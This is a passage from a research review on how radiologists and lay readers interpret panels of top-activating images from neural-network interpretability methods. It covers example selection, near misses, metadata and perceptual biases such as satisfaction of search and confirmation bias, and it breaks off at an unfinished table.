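Both numbers should be lower for experts than for lay people if experts discount all advice, but only the loss should be lower if they check the advice.

With similar photographs, lay people's uptake was about 36% and their loss about 24%, assuming that the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong were equally hard for people. Doctors' uptake was about 29%. With the bare prediction, uptake was more than a third for doctors and 28% for lay people. These figures give no sign that doctors discounted advice in general, but the comparison is rough because naming a disease and choosing between two options are very different tasks. The doctors' loss to wrong advice matters most for checking, but it is almost unmeasurable from an accuracy of 11.5%.

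In the 2021 X-ray study, the gap between radiologists' scores with right and wrong advice was no smaller than the other doctors' gap. It should have been smaller if radiologists had either discounted all advice or reliably caught the bad advice, so the study counts against a strong version of either explanation. Their lower ratings of wrong advice suggest that they noticed something was wrong but often followed the advice anyway.

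A sharper test would keep the advice fixed and change the examples. Someone who checks similar photographs should be swayed less by a poor match than by a good one, while someone who discounts advice should react weakly to both. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence, since three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. Among doctors who saw similar photographs, the difference between poorly and well rated explanations was 0.8 points (95% interval −13.8 to 15.4). Among lay people who received a correct prediction, it was 3.9 points (−4.9 to 12.7). Neither group clearly responded to quality, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a large response, especially among doctors.

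Nicolson and colleagues also developed a measure of appropriate reliance. Clinicians relied on the network appropriately if they moved toward its estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own, or did not move toward it when it was further away. Appropriate reliance was 65.8% with the estimate alone and 69.2% with prototypes (p = .3), so the prototypes did not clearly help clinicians decide when to follow the network. With prototypes, the more common mistake was to ignore a better estimate. The study had no lay group.

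Within a profession, experience has been a poor predictor of who benefits from AI support. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), a study of 76 dermatologists, the gain from explanations had almost no correlation with experience (−0.08, p = .55). In *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) likewise found that years of experience did not predict which of 140 radiologists would benefit from AI predictions. Both studies compared experts only with one another, so experts and lay people may still differ.

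To separate the two explanations, researchers would need both groups to answer the same cases before and after seeing the advice, on a task where neither group's initial accuracy is near zero or near perfect. They would also need enough wrong advice to measure its effect, and examples that fit the advice well in some cases and badly in others. They could also give the same clinicians advice on a subject they know nothing about, such as identifying bird species. Clinicians who discount advice in general should still resist it, while those who rely on checking it should become as easy to mislead as anyone else.

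The same design would work for panels. Readers could write their own name for a feature, see a proposed name that is right for half of the features, and then predict the feature's activation on new images. The 23-person comparison found no clear difference between machine-learning experts and lay people, but nobody proposed a name in it, so it doesn't show how either group would treat a wrong one. A reader who sees the wrong name first might look only for details that fit it, a form of confirmation bias. In Xu and colleagues' study, the share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

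## Choosing which examples to show

The researchers in those studies chose the examples that people judged. Making a panel of top-activating images involves choosing a dataset, picking images from it and deciding what else to show, and each choice may help one kind of reader more than another. Researchers do not seem to have varied these choices while comparing domain experts with lay people. The evidence on these choices comes from lay readers, machine-learning researchers and language models, so any effect on radiologists is an inference.

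### Which dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in the language model BERT depended on the text they searched. The neuron's top-activating sentences from the website Quora were questions about what songs meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

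The researchers then read sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Two people read each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and both readers found a pattern in 82% of those sets of sentences. They attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top sentences come from a different cluster in each one. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents that theme.

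Image networks have a similar problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a program to label 123 neurons by comparing their activations with objects that people had marked in two collections of photographs. The two collections produced very different labels for 60 neurons. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. The program could use only the objects marked in each collection, and some were much rarer in one than in the other. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of one collection and 0.5% of the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the network's training data.

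An audit should also use images from the place where the network will be used. In an intensive care unit, nearly every patient with a lot of fluid around the lung may have a drainage tube, while untreated fluid is more common in an outpatient clinic. If the feature responds to fluid, a panel made from the clinic's X-rays would probably include some without tubes, and the reader would have less reason to suspect that the feature responds to the tube. Making one panel from each source is an easy check. A radiologist would be more likely than other readers to notice which patients a dataset leaves out.

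A feature's score can change with the dataset, even when the datasets are similar. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe features from text examples, then scored how well the descriptions predicted activations. Average scores were fairly stable across datasets, but the scores of individual features were not. On one measure, the ten best-scoring features in two general collections of web text overlapped no more than chance would predict. Drawing new examples from the same text also reshuffled the ranking on most measures. An auditor who shows readers only the features that look clearest in one draw may therefore be choosing features that scored well by chance. The readers in this study were language models, and people might be more consistent.

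### How far down the ranking

Nine X-rays out of 50,000 are the top 0.02%, and a feature may respond to other things at moderate activation. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example using computer-generated images. At lower activations, one feature's images showed green, court-like surfaces with lines, often without a ball. At the highest activations, they all contained a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. A reader who saw only the top images would probably name the feature "tennis ball". This is one feature chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

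*Circuit Insights* (2025) makes the same point about text. If a feature responds to several things, its description depends on which of them appear among the top examples. The remedy is to sample examples from the whole range of activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model wrote better descriptions from examples sampled this way than from top examples alone.

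Researchers divide the activation range in different ways. *DECODE* (2026) ranks the activating inputs by strength and takes five examples from each quarter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also takes five from each quarter, and adds up to ten top examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) divides the activation scale into four equal-width bands for its test passages.

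Splitting examples into equal-sized groups gives a very different panel from splitting them into equal activation ranges when most activations are weak. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 X-rays, with activations of up to 10, but 800 of them are below 1. If the panel draws equally from each quarter of the X-rays, ranked by activation, three-quarters of its images will barely activate the feature, because the weakest 750 X-rays all have activations below 1. Drawing equally from the ranges 0–2.5, 2.5–5, 5–7.5 and 7.5–10 would give much more of the panel to stronger activations.

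People also struggle to use top-ranked examples to recognize middle-ranked ones, as the harder test in the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues showed. The researchers considered whether the test was unfair because units might respond to something different at lower activations. They found that the activations formed one smooth distribution rather than separate clumps, and concluded that the units probably behaved the same way throughout. This evidence is not conclusive, because a feature could respond to courts at high activations and balls at lower ones and still have a smooth distribution. The study also didn't test whether adding moderate exemplars to the panel would have helped.

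For the X-ray feature, examples with moderate activation would probably help radiologists most. A small amount of fluid only blunts the sharp corner at the bottom of the lung, which a lay reader could easily miss. A radiologist who saw that activation rose with the amount of fluid would have reason to doubt the tube explanation, since a tube is usually either there or not. Printing the activation under each image and sorting the images by activation might help lay readers see the same trend.

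### How many exemplars, and how different

People did better with nine examples than with one, but the benefit probably levels off. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showing a language model 40 examples instead of 10 raised scores by only a few hundredths, and 60 examples did no better than 40.

More exemplars also add little if they are nearly the same image. The earlier one-in-500 chance of finding tubes in all nine X-rays by coincidence assumed that the X-rays were unrelated. But patients in intensive care often have an X-ray every day. If the nine images came from three patients, and each patient had a tube in all three of their images or in none, the chance would be 0.5³, or one in eight. An auditor should therefore allow only one image per patient.

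*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* reduced repetition by using a program to choose the five least similar images from each feature's top 20. The collection contained 909,873 image slices from 1,844 scans, or about 490 per scan, so the top five could otherwise have been neighboring slices from one patient. This could still happen if all 20 came from the same scan. The researchers did not compare their selection with the plain top five, and the only reader was a vision-language model, so it is unclear how much the varied images helped.

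Varied examples should make accidental similarities less common, which would help every reader. But they may help experts more, as with the earlier tissue slides that only a pathologist can connect. Near-duplicates, by contrast, make a panel look coherent even to someone who doesn't understand it.

### Contrast images from the same category

Contrast images can let readers pass a forced-choice test without finding what the exemplars share. If a feature responds to fish scales, its exemplars will mostly be fish, and the weakest images in the collection might be dogs. When one of the two new photographs shows a fish and the other a dog, the reader can choose correctly by telling a fish from a dog, without noticing the scales.

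In the March 2026 revision of *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues tested a way to block this shortcut. They recruited 481 people online for three experiments and analyzed the answers of the 392 who successfully completed them. Each person did 40 trials on either neurons or *dictionary features*, which are learned directions meant to separate the patterns that a neuron mixes.

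To get a dictionary feature, the researchers took the 300 photographs that most activated a neuron and recorded the activations of its whole layer in a table A. They then looked for two smaller tables, Z and D, that made

‖A − ZDᵀ‖

as small as possible, with no negative numbers in either table. Each of the ten columns of D is a direction, and Z records how strongly the images use it. For each neuron, they kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

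In Experiment I, the contrast images came from the 20 photographs that activated the feature least, whatever they showed. In Experiments II and III, the researchers looked up the ImageNet categories of the exemplars and searched the 400 least activating photographs for nine from the same categories. If they couldn't find enough, they moved up to broader categories in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, for up to four rounds. This failed for one of the 80 units tested in Experiment II, and they excluded it.

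| Experiment | Network | Contrast images | Neurons | Dictionary features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with dictionary features than with neurons in all three experiments. In Experiments II and III, accuracy with dictionary features rose with layer depth (r = 0.35 and 0.38), while accuracy with neurons showed no clear trend. People also did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 with dictionary features but not with neurons, so the choice between explaining neurons and dictionary features can change which network seems easier to understand.

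With matched categories, the advantage of dictionary features on ResNet50 grew from 4.7 points to 8.9. Based on the published margins of error, the 95% interval for this increase is about 1 to 7 points. One explanation is that sorting by category had helped people with neurons whose exemplars had no clear theme. If it had helped equally with neurons and dictionary features, both scores should have fallen, but accuracy with dictionary features rose slightly. That rise could be chance, or the matched images may have helped people find the pattern, because a reader who sees dogs on both sides of the panel can ignore everything that dogs have in common.

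Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and judged that the control had only partly worked. The broader categories may be one reason, because two images can both count as "animal" and still be easy to sort.

An unmatched panel for a medical network could contrast chest X-rays with knee scans. Lay readers could easily tell these apart, so the test would hide any advantage a radiologist had. Matching by body part and scan type would remove that shortcut, and hospitals usually record both. Matching by disease is harder because somebody has to diagnose the contrast images.

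### Near misses for the chest X-ray

Even a well-matched set of chest X-rays may not show whether the feature responds to the fluid or the tube. The panel also needs *near misses*, images that resemble the exemplars but lack one suspected cause of the activation. For example, the auditor could find some X-rays that show fluid without a tube and others that show a tube without fluid, and record the feature's activation on both.

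| Fluid, no tube | Tube, no fluid | Rule that survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| strong | weak | Fluid |
| weak | strong | Tube |
| weak | weak | Fluid and tube together |
| strong | strong | Either one |

Either kind of near miss alone would leave two possible rules. For example, a strong response to fluid without a tube rules out "tube" and "fluid and tube together", but fits both "fluid" and "either one". In the finished panel, near misses with a strong response go with the exemplars, and those with a weak response go with the contrast images. If the feature responds to fluid, the reader will see fluid without a tube among the exemplars and a tube without fluid among the contrast images.

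A lay reader might be able to make this comparison, but choosing the X-rays for it takes medical knowledge. Doctors tend to drain large collections of fluid, so X-rays without a tube will often show smaller collections. If the feature responds weakly to those X-rays, it could be because it activates strongly only when there is a tube, or only when there is a lot of fluid. To tell which, somebody has to find untreated patients with as much fluid as the patients in the exemplars.

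X-rays with a tube but no fluid are also tricky to use as near misses. Doctors also use chest tubes to release trapped air, and those X-rays may show a collapsed lung and a tube in a different position. A better near miss would be an X-ray of a patient whose fluid has drained but whose tube is still in place. If that patient was lying down, any remaining fluid could spread behind the lung and leave only a faint haze, so an image that looks clear to a lay person may still show fluid. The auditor can't rely on written reports to sort the images either, because radiologists sometimes don't mention tubes and catheters in them.

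The number of combinations doubles with each additional suspect. Three suspects, such as fluid, a tube and lying in bed, give 2³ = 8 combinations, some of which may be too rare to find. The choice of suspects also matters, because near misses test only rules that somebody has thought of. A radiologist might suggest pneumonia or trapped air, while a machine-learning expert might suggest the letter that marks the side of the body or a border left by the scanner. Auditors should ask both experts before building the panel.

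Computers can suggest some near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests descriptions on texts that activate a similar feature but not the one described. For the X-ray feature, this method might find cases of pneumonia, which a radiologist could check. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) rebuilds each image twice, once with the feature's activation turned down and once with it turned up. If the fluid faded and the tube stayed, the reader would have a near miss made from the same patient's X-ray. However, the program that rebuilds the image could change both the fluid and the tube, or add something no real X-ray contains.

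Near misses should narrow the gap between lay readers and the radiologist when the difference is easy to see, as with a tube, but would probably widen it when the difference is subtle, as between fluid and pneumonia.

### Marking the active region

A panel can also show where in each image the feature is active. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes two common ways to do this. A heat map colors the active regions, while a mask hides everything else.

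*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared the same panels with and without marks. In the study, 38 volunteers saw the top ten images for features from early and late layers of a network and rated how interpretable each feature was from 1 to 5. No volunteer saw both versions of a panel. With marks, ratings rose by about half a point on average for early features, which tend to be simple patterns, and by less for late ones. The largest gains were 3 points for a feature that responded to backgrounds and 2.5 for one that responded to upward curves.

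These gains are probably overstated. The published comparison covers only features that averaged 2.5 or less when shown without marks. With 38 people in ten groups, about four people rated each version, so some features would have scored low just because they got harsh raters. Their scores would tend to rise with a new group even if the marks had no effect. Higher ratings also don't show that people understood the features better, since nobody had to predict an activation.

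Tests of accuracy are less encouraging. In the earlier experiment with partly covered photographs, blurring the exemplars outside one patch did not help the crowd workers. In Elisha, Barkan and colleagues' *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted region to one of five panels. They chose correctly 72% of the time with the researchers' method, and 58% and 34% of the time with two older ones. But every method highlighted a region, so the study doesn't show whether highlighting helped.

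Marks can also be imprecise. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a network designed so that the contributions of individual pixels add up exactly to the activation, but for most networks, researchers stretch a coarse grid of activations over the image. If the grid is seven cells wide, each cell covers a seventh of the image's width, and a cell at the bottom of the lung could easily contain both the fluid and the tube. Marking that cell would rule out the letter in the corner but wouldn't show whether the feature responds to the fluid or the tube.

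Marks would probably narrow the gap between radiologists and lay readers, as the star did in the experiment on lung nodules. Marks might also help radiologists notice something they normally ignore, such as that letter. Masks could make the task harder for radiologists, because they hide the rest of the chest, which gives radiologists the context for their first impression. Showing a heat map beside an unmarked copy of the image would keep that context.

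### Age, scanner and other metadata

Metadata can reveal details that are hard to see in an image, such as the patient's age, the type of scanner or whether the patient was in bed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, the model that named the features received metadata along with the images, and some of its names mentioned demographics. The researchers did not repeat the naming without metadata, so the demographic terms could have come from the metadata rather than from the images.

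In one of their own examples, they used the named features to search for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient. The search with the better of the two networks found the right kind of scan and body part but did not reliably match the patient's age. This was a single search, but it suggests that an age in a feature's name may not mean much.

Showing more metadata also makes coincidences more likely. If a panel lists 20 unrelated details, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a pattern by accident, the reader would find at least one false pattern 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Even a real pattern may be indirect. A network that receives only the image has no access to the patient's age in the hospital's records, but it may respond to signs of age in the bones.

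Auditors can make metadata more useful by showing how common each detail is in the whole dataset. For example, "In bed: 9 of 9 exemplars, 30% of all X-rays" would give the reader a reason to suspect that the feature responds to something about X-rays taken in bed, but it wouldn't if the second figure were 90%. If somebody labeled the tubes, the panel could also show how common tubes are among X-rays with a similar amount of fluid.

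Metadata could help lay readers most by supplying details that a radiologist can already see, such as whether an X-ray was taken in bed. A machine-learning expert might give more weight to the scanner's model, knowing that networks sometimes learn to recognize equipment. A patient's age could suggest a diagnosis to a radiologist, who might then give the feature a more specific name than the images support. An auditor could ask readers to name the feature before and after seeing the metadata, then check which readers changed their minds and whether their predictions improved.

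## Perceptual biases in reading a panel of examples, and tests for them

People can misread even a carefully chosen panel. Psychologists have measured several predictable mistakes in experts and novices, mostly by asking them to search one image at a time for a known target, such as a tumor. Only one of the biases described here, seeing patterns in unrelated examples, has been measured on anything close to a feature panel, so we can only infer how the others affect the way people read panels.

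### Overlooking something in plain view

Drew, Võ and Wolfe's *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013) is the best-known medical experiment on inattentional blindness. Participants searched lung CT scans for nodules, and the last of five scans also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, report that 20 of the 24 radiologists missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training. More than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

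The radiologists may have had a small advantage, but only four people noticed the gorilla. If expertise made no difference, all four would be radiologists about 5% of the time. Hults and colleagues conclude that the study provides no clear evidence about expertise. They also describe an experiment in which 33 of 50 radiologists who were looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass, and years of experience did not predict who reported it.

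Experts can overlook things that novices notice. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to compare pairs of prints, the last of which contained an image of a gorilla. For half of each group, the gorilla was small and near the edge of the print, and six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it. For the other half, it covered most of the print and looked like ridges thickened by firm pressure. Only two of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with nine of 20 novices (p = .022), although the analysts spent about twice as long on the prints.

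Analysts learn to disregard differences in pressure, because the same finger leaves different marks each time. Robson and Tangen think this is why the analysts missed the large gorilla. But the result was no longer significant when the researchers counted only people who mentioned the gorilla before any follow-up question. The analysts were also about 20 years older on average, and older people may notice less.

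Radiologists have little reason to look closely at the letter that marks the side of the body on a chest X-ray, so it resembles the gorilla made of ridges. But someone reading a panel has to say what the images share, and the letter could be the answer. Missing it would not be inattentional blindness under the strict definition that Hults and colleagues use, which requires the missed object to be irrelevant to the task. Radiologists may therefore overlook fewer things on panels than the gorilla experiments suggest.

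An auditor can test whether a reader notices an artifact without prompting by pasting the same letter into all nine exemplars, but not the contrast images, and asking what the exemplars share. The auditor then asks the reader to look for a letter, to confirm that it was visible. Only the first such panel measures unprompted noticing, because the reader will look for letters in later ones. The test therefore needs many readers rather than many panels. With 20 readers in each group, only a large difference would be clear, such as the one between 10% and 45% in the fingerprint experiment.

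### Stopping after the first explanation

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another. They have known about this since the 1960s and call it *satisfaction of search*, from the idea that the first finding satisfies the reader, who then stops looking.

*Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 undergraduates. Participants found 52.2% of simulated lesions that appeared alone, but only 29.6% after finding another lesion in an otherwise identical image. The drop was about the same in both groups, but the experienced group was no better at finding lesions in general, so the simulated images may not have drawn on their skill.

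In Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues' *Satisfaction of search* (2026), people looked for semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests. Lay people found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 48.1% of those that shared a scene with an obvious face. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% and 50.0%, respectively. The radiologists' drop was 8 points larger, but the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published test statistics, is about 7 points. Radiologists have no special training in finding faces among trees, so the experiment shows only that being a radiologist gives no general protection against missing a faint target when an obvious one is present.

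Researchers disagree about why people miss a second target after finding the first. The lay people in the forest experiment did stop early. In scenes where they missed the faint face, they searched for 12.8 seconds if they had found an obvious one and 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. Those who searched longer after finding an obvious face also found more faint ones. But Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, describe other experiments in which people missed the second target without stopping early. The first target may occupy attention and memory, or it may lead people to look for more of the same kind.

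The results from the simulated mammograms give the last explanation some support, at least for novices. Novices found 36.7% of second lesions when they were the same type as the first and 18.9% when they were a different type. The experienced group found about 29% in both cases.

Someone who spots the fluid on a panel may write "fluid" and never examine the tube or the letter. A reader who keeps searching may look only for other diseases. The natural check is to require a second hypothesis by asking, "Suppose the feature does not respond to fluid. What else could it respond to?" The 2021 review describes an experiment by Cain and Mitroff in which people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared once they had found it. An auditor could imitate this by covering the fluid in all nine images before asking the question. The cover would also hide part of the tube, so this would work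 best for helping readers notice things elsewhere in the image.

Requiring a second hypothesis could also encourage readers to invent one. To test for this, the auditor should ask for a second hypothesis on panels with and without a planted second cause, and count how often readers name that cause in each case.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth.

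Experts also miss more targets in their own work when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half of the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than in the separate session.

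The effect depends on what people know about how common the target is. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had medical professionals and novices judge whether blood cells were abnormal. With feedback on their answers, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells became rarer, though the experts changed less. Without feedback, the change in prevalence had little or no effect. The paper cites other experiments in which people who already knew that targets were rare became more cautious about reporting them, even without feedback.

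In *Hip fracture or not?*, specialists became more cautious when fractures were rare, but less expert doctors from other fields, such as pediatricians and dentists, became more likely to report one. Similarly, people judging colored dots without feedback counted more purple dots as blue when blue dots became rare.

How readers label panels may depend on how many features in the audit respond to artifacts. If two out of 100 do, a reader may get used to naming anatomy and disease. An audit usually gives no feedback, so the sequence of panels alone might have little effect. But a radiologist has years of experience with images in which the interesting part was nearly always the patient, and may expect the same of the panels. A lay reader has no such expectation and might start to see artifacts in too many panels.

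Planting artifact panels at a known rate tests for this, but it also changes what readers notice. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays containing a T, with feedback, among 250 ordinary ones. When the target could be a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Planting letters in X-rays might therefore make readers better at noticing letters but no better at noticing lines left by a scanner.

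An auditor could measure how much rarity matters by planting artifacts in 5% of the panels for one group of readers and 30% for another, then comparing the groups on the same few panels. If the 30% group catches many more of the artifacts in those shared panels, a single reader working through an ordinary set of features will probably miss artifacts they could have recognized.

### Carry-over from one image to the next

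People tend to judge an image as more like the one they have just seen than it really is, an effect called *serial dependence*. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, showed 13 radiologists and 11 untrained students a blurred shape on a mammogram for half a second, then had them adjust another shape to match it. When the previous shape was ten steps away on the researchers' similarity scale, answers were off by about 1.3 steps toward it. The bias was about the same in both groups. It was strongest between similar shapes and could last for around ten seconds.

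The shapes did not look much like real lesions. *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram* (Ren, Canas-Bajo and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with realistic computer-generated mammograms and lay participants. The participants' answers were again biased toward the previous one or two images.

This should matter most when a reader scrolls through X-rays one at a time. After a large collection of fluid, a slightly blunted corner of the lung might look like more fluid than it is. Nobody seems to have tested this with nine images on the screen together. The effect is unlikely to carry over from one panel to the next, since people spend much longer than ten seconds on each. A separate effect is that readers may remember the last feature's name and expect something similar.

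The auditor should shuffle the test images separately for each reader. The previous image can still pull each person's ratings, but it won't pull everyone's in the same direction. To measure this pull, the auditor can show the same test image to some readers after a strongly activating image and to others after a weakly activating one, then compare their ratings. Sorting the exemplars by activation may help lay readers see a trend, but it puts similar images next to each other. A reasonable compromise is to sort the panel and shuffle the test images.

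### Looking for agreement

Wason (1960), in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each one fit, and announced the rule when they felt sure. A typical student guessed "even numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12, and became more confident when it fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right on their first announcement.

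In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) called this tendency to test cases one expects to fit *positive testing*, and argued that it is often sensible. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 50,000 X-rays, and a reader's rule also picks out 1,000, of which 500 activate the feature. Testing an X-ray that fits the rule will expose the mistake half the time, compared with about 1% of the time (500 / 49,000) for one that doesn't. But when the rule is too narrow, as the students' was, every case that fits it also fits the true rule, so positive tests can never expose the error.

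A panel reverses this situation, because the auditor chooses the images by their activation. An exemplar that doesn't fit a rule shows that the rule is too narrow, but only contrast images that do fit it can show that a rule is too broad, such as "chest X-ray". If all the exemplars come from the top of the ranking, even a rule that is too narrow may go unnoticed, as "tennis ball" would for the feature that also responded to courts.

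Readers may also stretch a rule to cover an image that doesn't fit it. Someone who has settled on "fluid" after seven X-rays may decide that the faint haze in the eighth is fluid too. Radiologists have more ways to explain an exception than lay people do, and some of their explanations will be right. No experiment has compared how often experts and lay people stretch a rule when reading panels.

An auditor can detect stretching with a second reader who has the same training but has not seen the panel. The auditor mixes the nine exemplars with similar X-rays, removes the labels, and asks the second reader which ones show fluid. If the first reader saw fluid in all nine exemplars and the second sees it in six, the first probably stretched the rule. To counter positive testing, the auditor can ask readers to describe an X-ray that would prove their rule wrong. The auditor then finds one like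 it and shows them how strongly the feature activates on it.

### Seeing a pattern in unrelated images

Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT comes closest to measuring a bias in reading panels, although it used sentences. Its readers found patterns in 80% of top-activating sets and 14% of random sets. Treating these as hits and false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.9. Someone who found a theme in 80% of real panels and 60% of random ones would have the same hit rate but a d′ of only 0.6.

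Unrelated images share more than people might expect, especially if the reader tolerates exceptions. Suppose a reader looks at nine random X-rays and considers 30 independent properties, each present in half of all X-rays. There is about a 6% chance that at least one property appears in all nine images, but about a 94% chance that at least one appears in seven or more. Descriptions such as "mostly older patients" or "usually an enlarged heart" are therefore very weak evidence about the feature.

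It is unclear who is most at risk. Radiologists know more properties to look for, so they have more chances to find a coincidental match, but they may also know which properties are common. Waite and colleagues warn that knowing what to look for does not stop radiologists from "creative reading", or seeing things that aren't there, such as taking overlapping shadows for a nodule. In the simulated mammogram experiment, the false positive rate did not differ significantly between experienced participants (56.4%) and novices (62.5%).

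False alarms were much rarer in the forest scenes, where lay people clicked on a supposed face in only about 6% of the scenes without one. People probably make more false alarms when reading panels than when searching for faces, because they know what a face looks like but almost anything can count as a theme.

To check for this, a study can include panels with no theme and allow readers to answer "nothing in common". The simplest version uses nine randomly drawn X-rays, but these may look bland beside real exemplars, and readers could learn to recognize them by that. A harder version uses one top exemplar from each of nine features, all showing the same body part in different patients. Random directions in the network are a poor source of panels with no theme, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' readers found patterns in most of those sets too.

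The auditor should know exactly how many panels are incoherent, while readers should know only that some are. If very few are incoherent, the prevalence effect may make readers reluctant to say that a panel has no theme. The auditor should also use several different incoherent panels, because any one random panel may have a real theme by accident.

### Naming the disease when the feature follows an artifact

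The mistake most specific to domain experts is naming a clinical finding when the feature responds to a tube, a marker or a flaw left by the scanner. An expert may not notice the artifact, as with the gorilla made of ridges, or may notice it and leave it out because their job is to report disease.

Medical devices can go unnoticed on scans. Hults and colleagues mention a 15-centimeter piece of catheter that went unnoticed in a patient for 12 years, despite X-rays and CT scans. Nobody was looking for it because it wasn't supposed to be there. But radiologists do check the position of a chest drain, so if they write "fluid" for a feature that responds to the drain, they have probably seen the drain and decided it wasn't what mattered.

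In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether people can detect such false cues from explanations. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning. At first, 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and ten trusted the classifier. After seeing which parts of the images influenced the predictions, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted it. No control group looked at the photographs twice without the explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time.

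Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested cues less obvious than snow in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They examined several kinds of explanation, including one that shows the training images most relevant to a prediction. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know which cue to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

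Neither study compared domain experts with lay people on panels of top-activating images. It is therefore unknown how often radiologists mistake an artifact feature for a disease feature, and whether lay people do so less often.

Experts could well do better. They can name the artifacts of their field, and Sheridan and Reingold explain that having learned what a normal image looks like helps them notice departures from it. A lay person might not realize that a bright line is a tube rather than a rib. The pathologists who read a network's features in 2025 identified some as artifacts. Similarly, in a simulated traffic stop described by Hults and colleagues, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers.

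The gun and the fingerprint gorilla suggest that the two views may each hold for a different kind of artifact. A gun matters to the police, while fingerprint analysts learn to ignore uneven pressure. Radiologists should likewise be better at spotting artifacts that affect their work, such as a misplaced tube or blur from a patient who moved, than harmless and familiar ones, such as the style of a letter or a slight difference in brightness between two scanners. If so, an audit should test both kinds rather than ask whether experts are better at spotting artifacts in general.

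The auditor can build such a test without knowing what any real feature means. They score each X-ray by whether it contains a particular letter, treat the score as the activation, and choose nine X-rays that show both the letter and fluid. At this stage the panel fits either explanation, so a good reader should list both. The auditor first asks what all the images share, then which of these the feature responds to. A reader who never mentions the letter has missed it, and one who mentions it in the first answer but gives only "fluid" in the second has dismissed it.

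Next, the auditor adds near misses for the fluid and the letter and repeats the question. The auditor should also include a version in which fluid is the true cause and the letter is incidental, because otherwise a reader who always blamed an artifact would get a perfect score. Machine-learning experts may be the most likely to do this, since those in Taparia and colleagues' survey were much more willing than lay people to believe that a network used an odd-looking concept.

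### Matching checks to readers

Where no experiment has compared the groups, the reader most at risk is a guess.

| Bias | Reader most at risk | Strength of evidence | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
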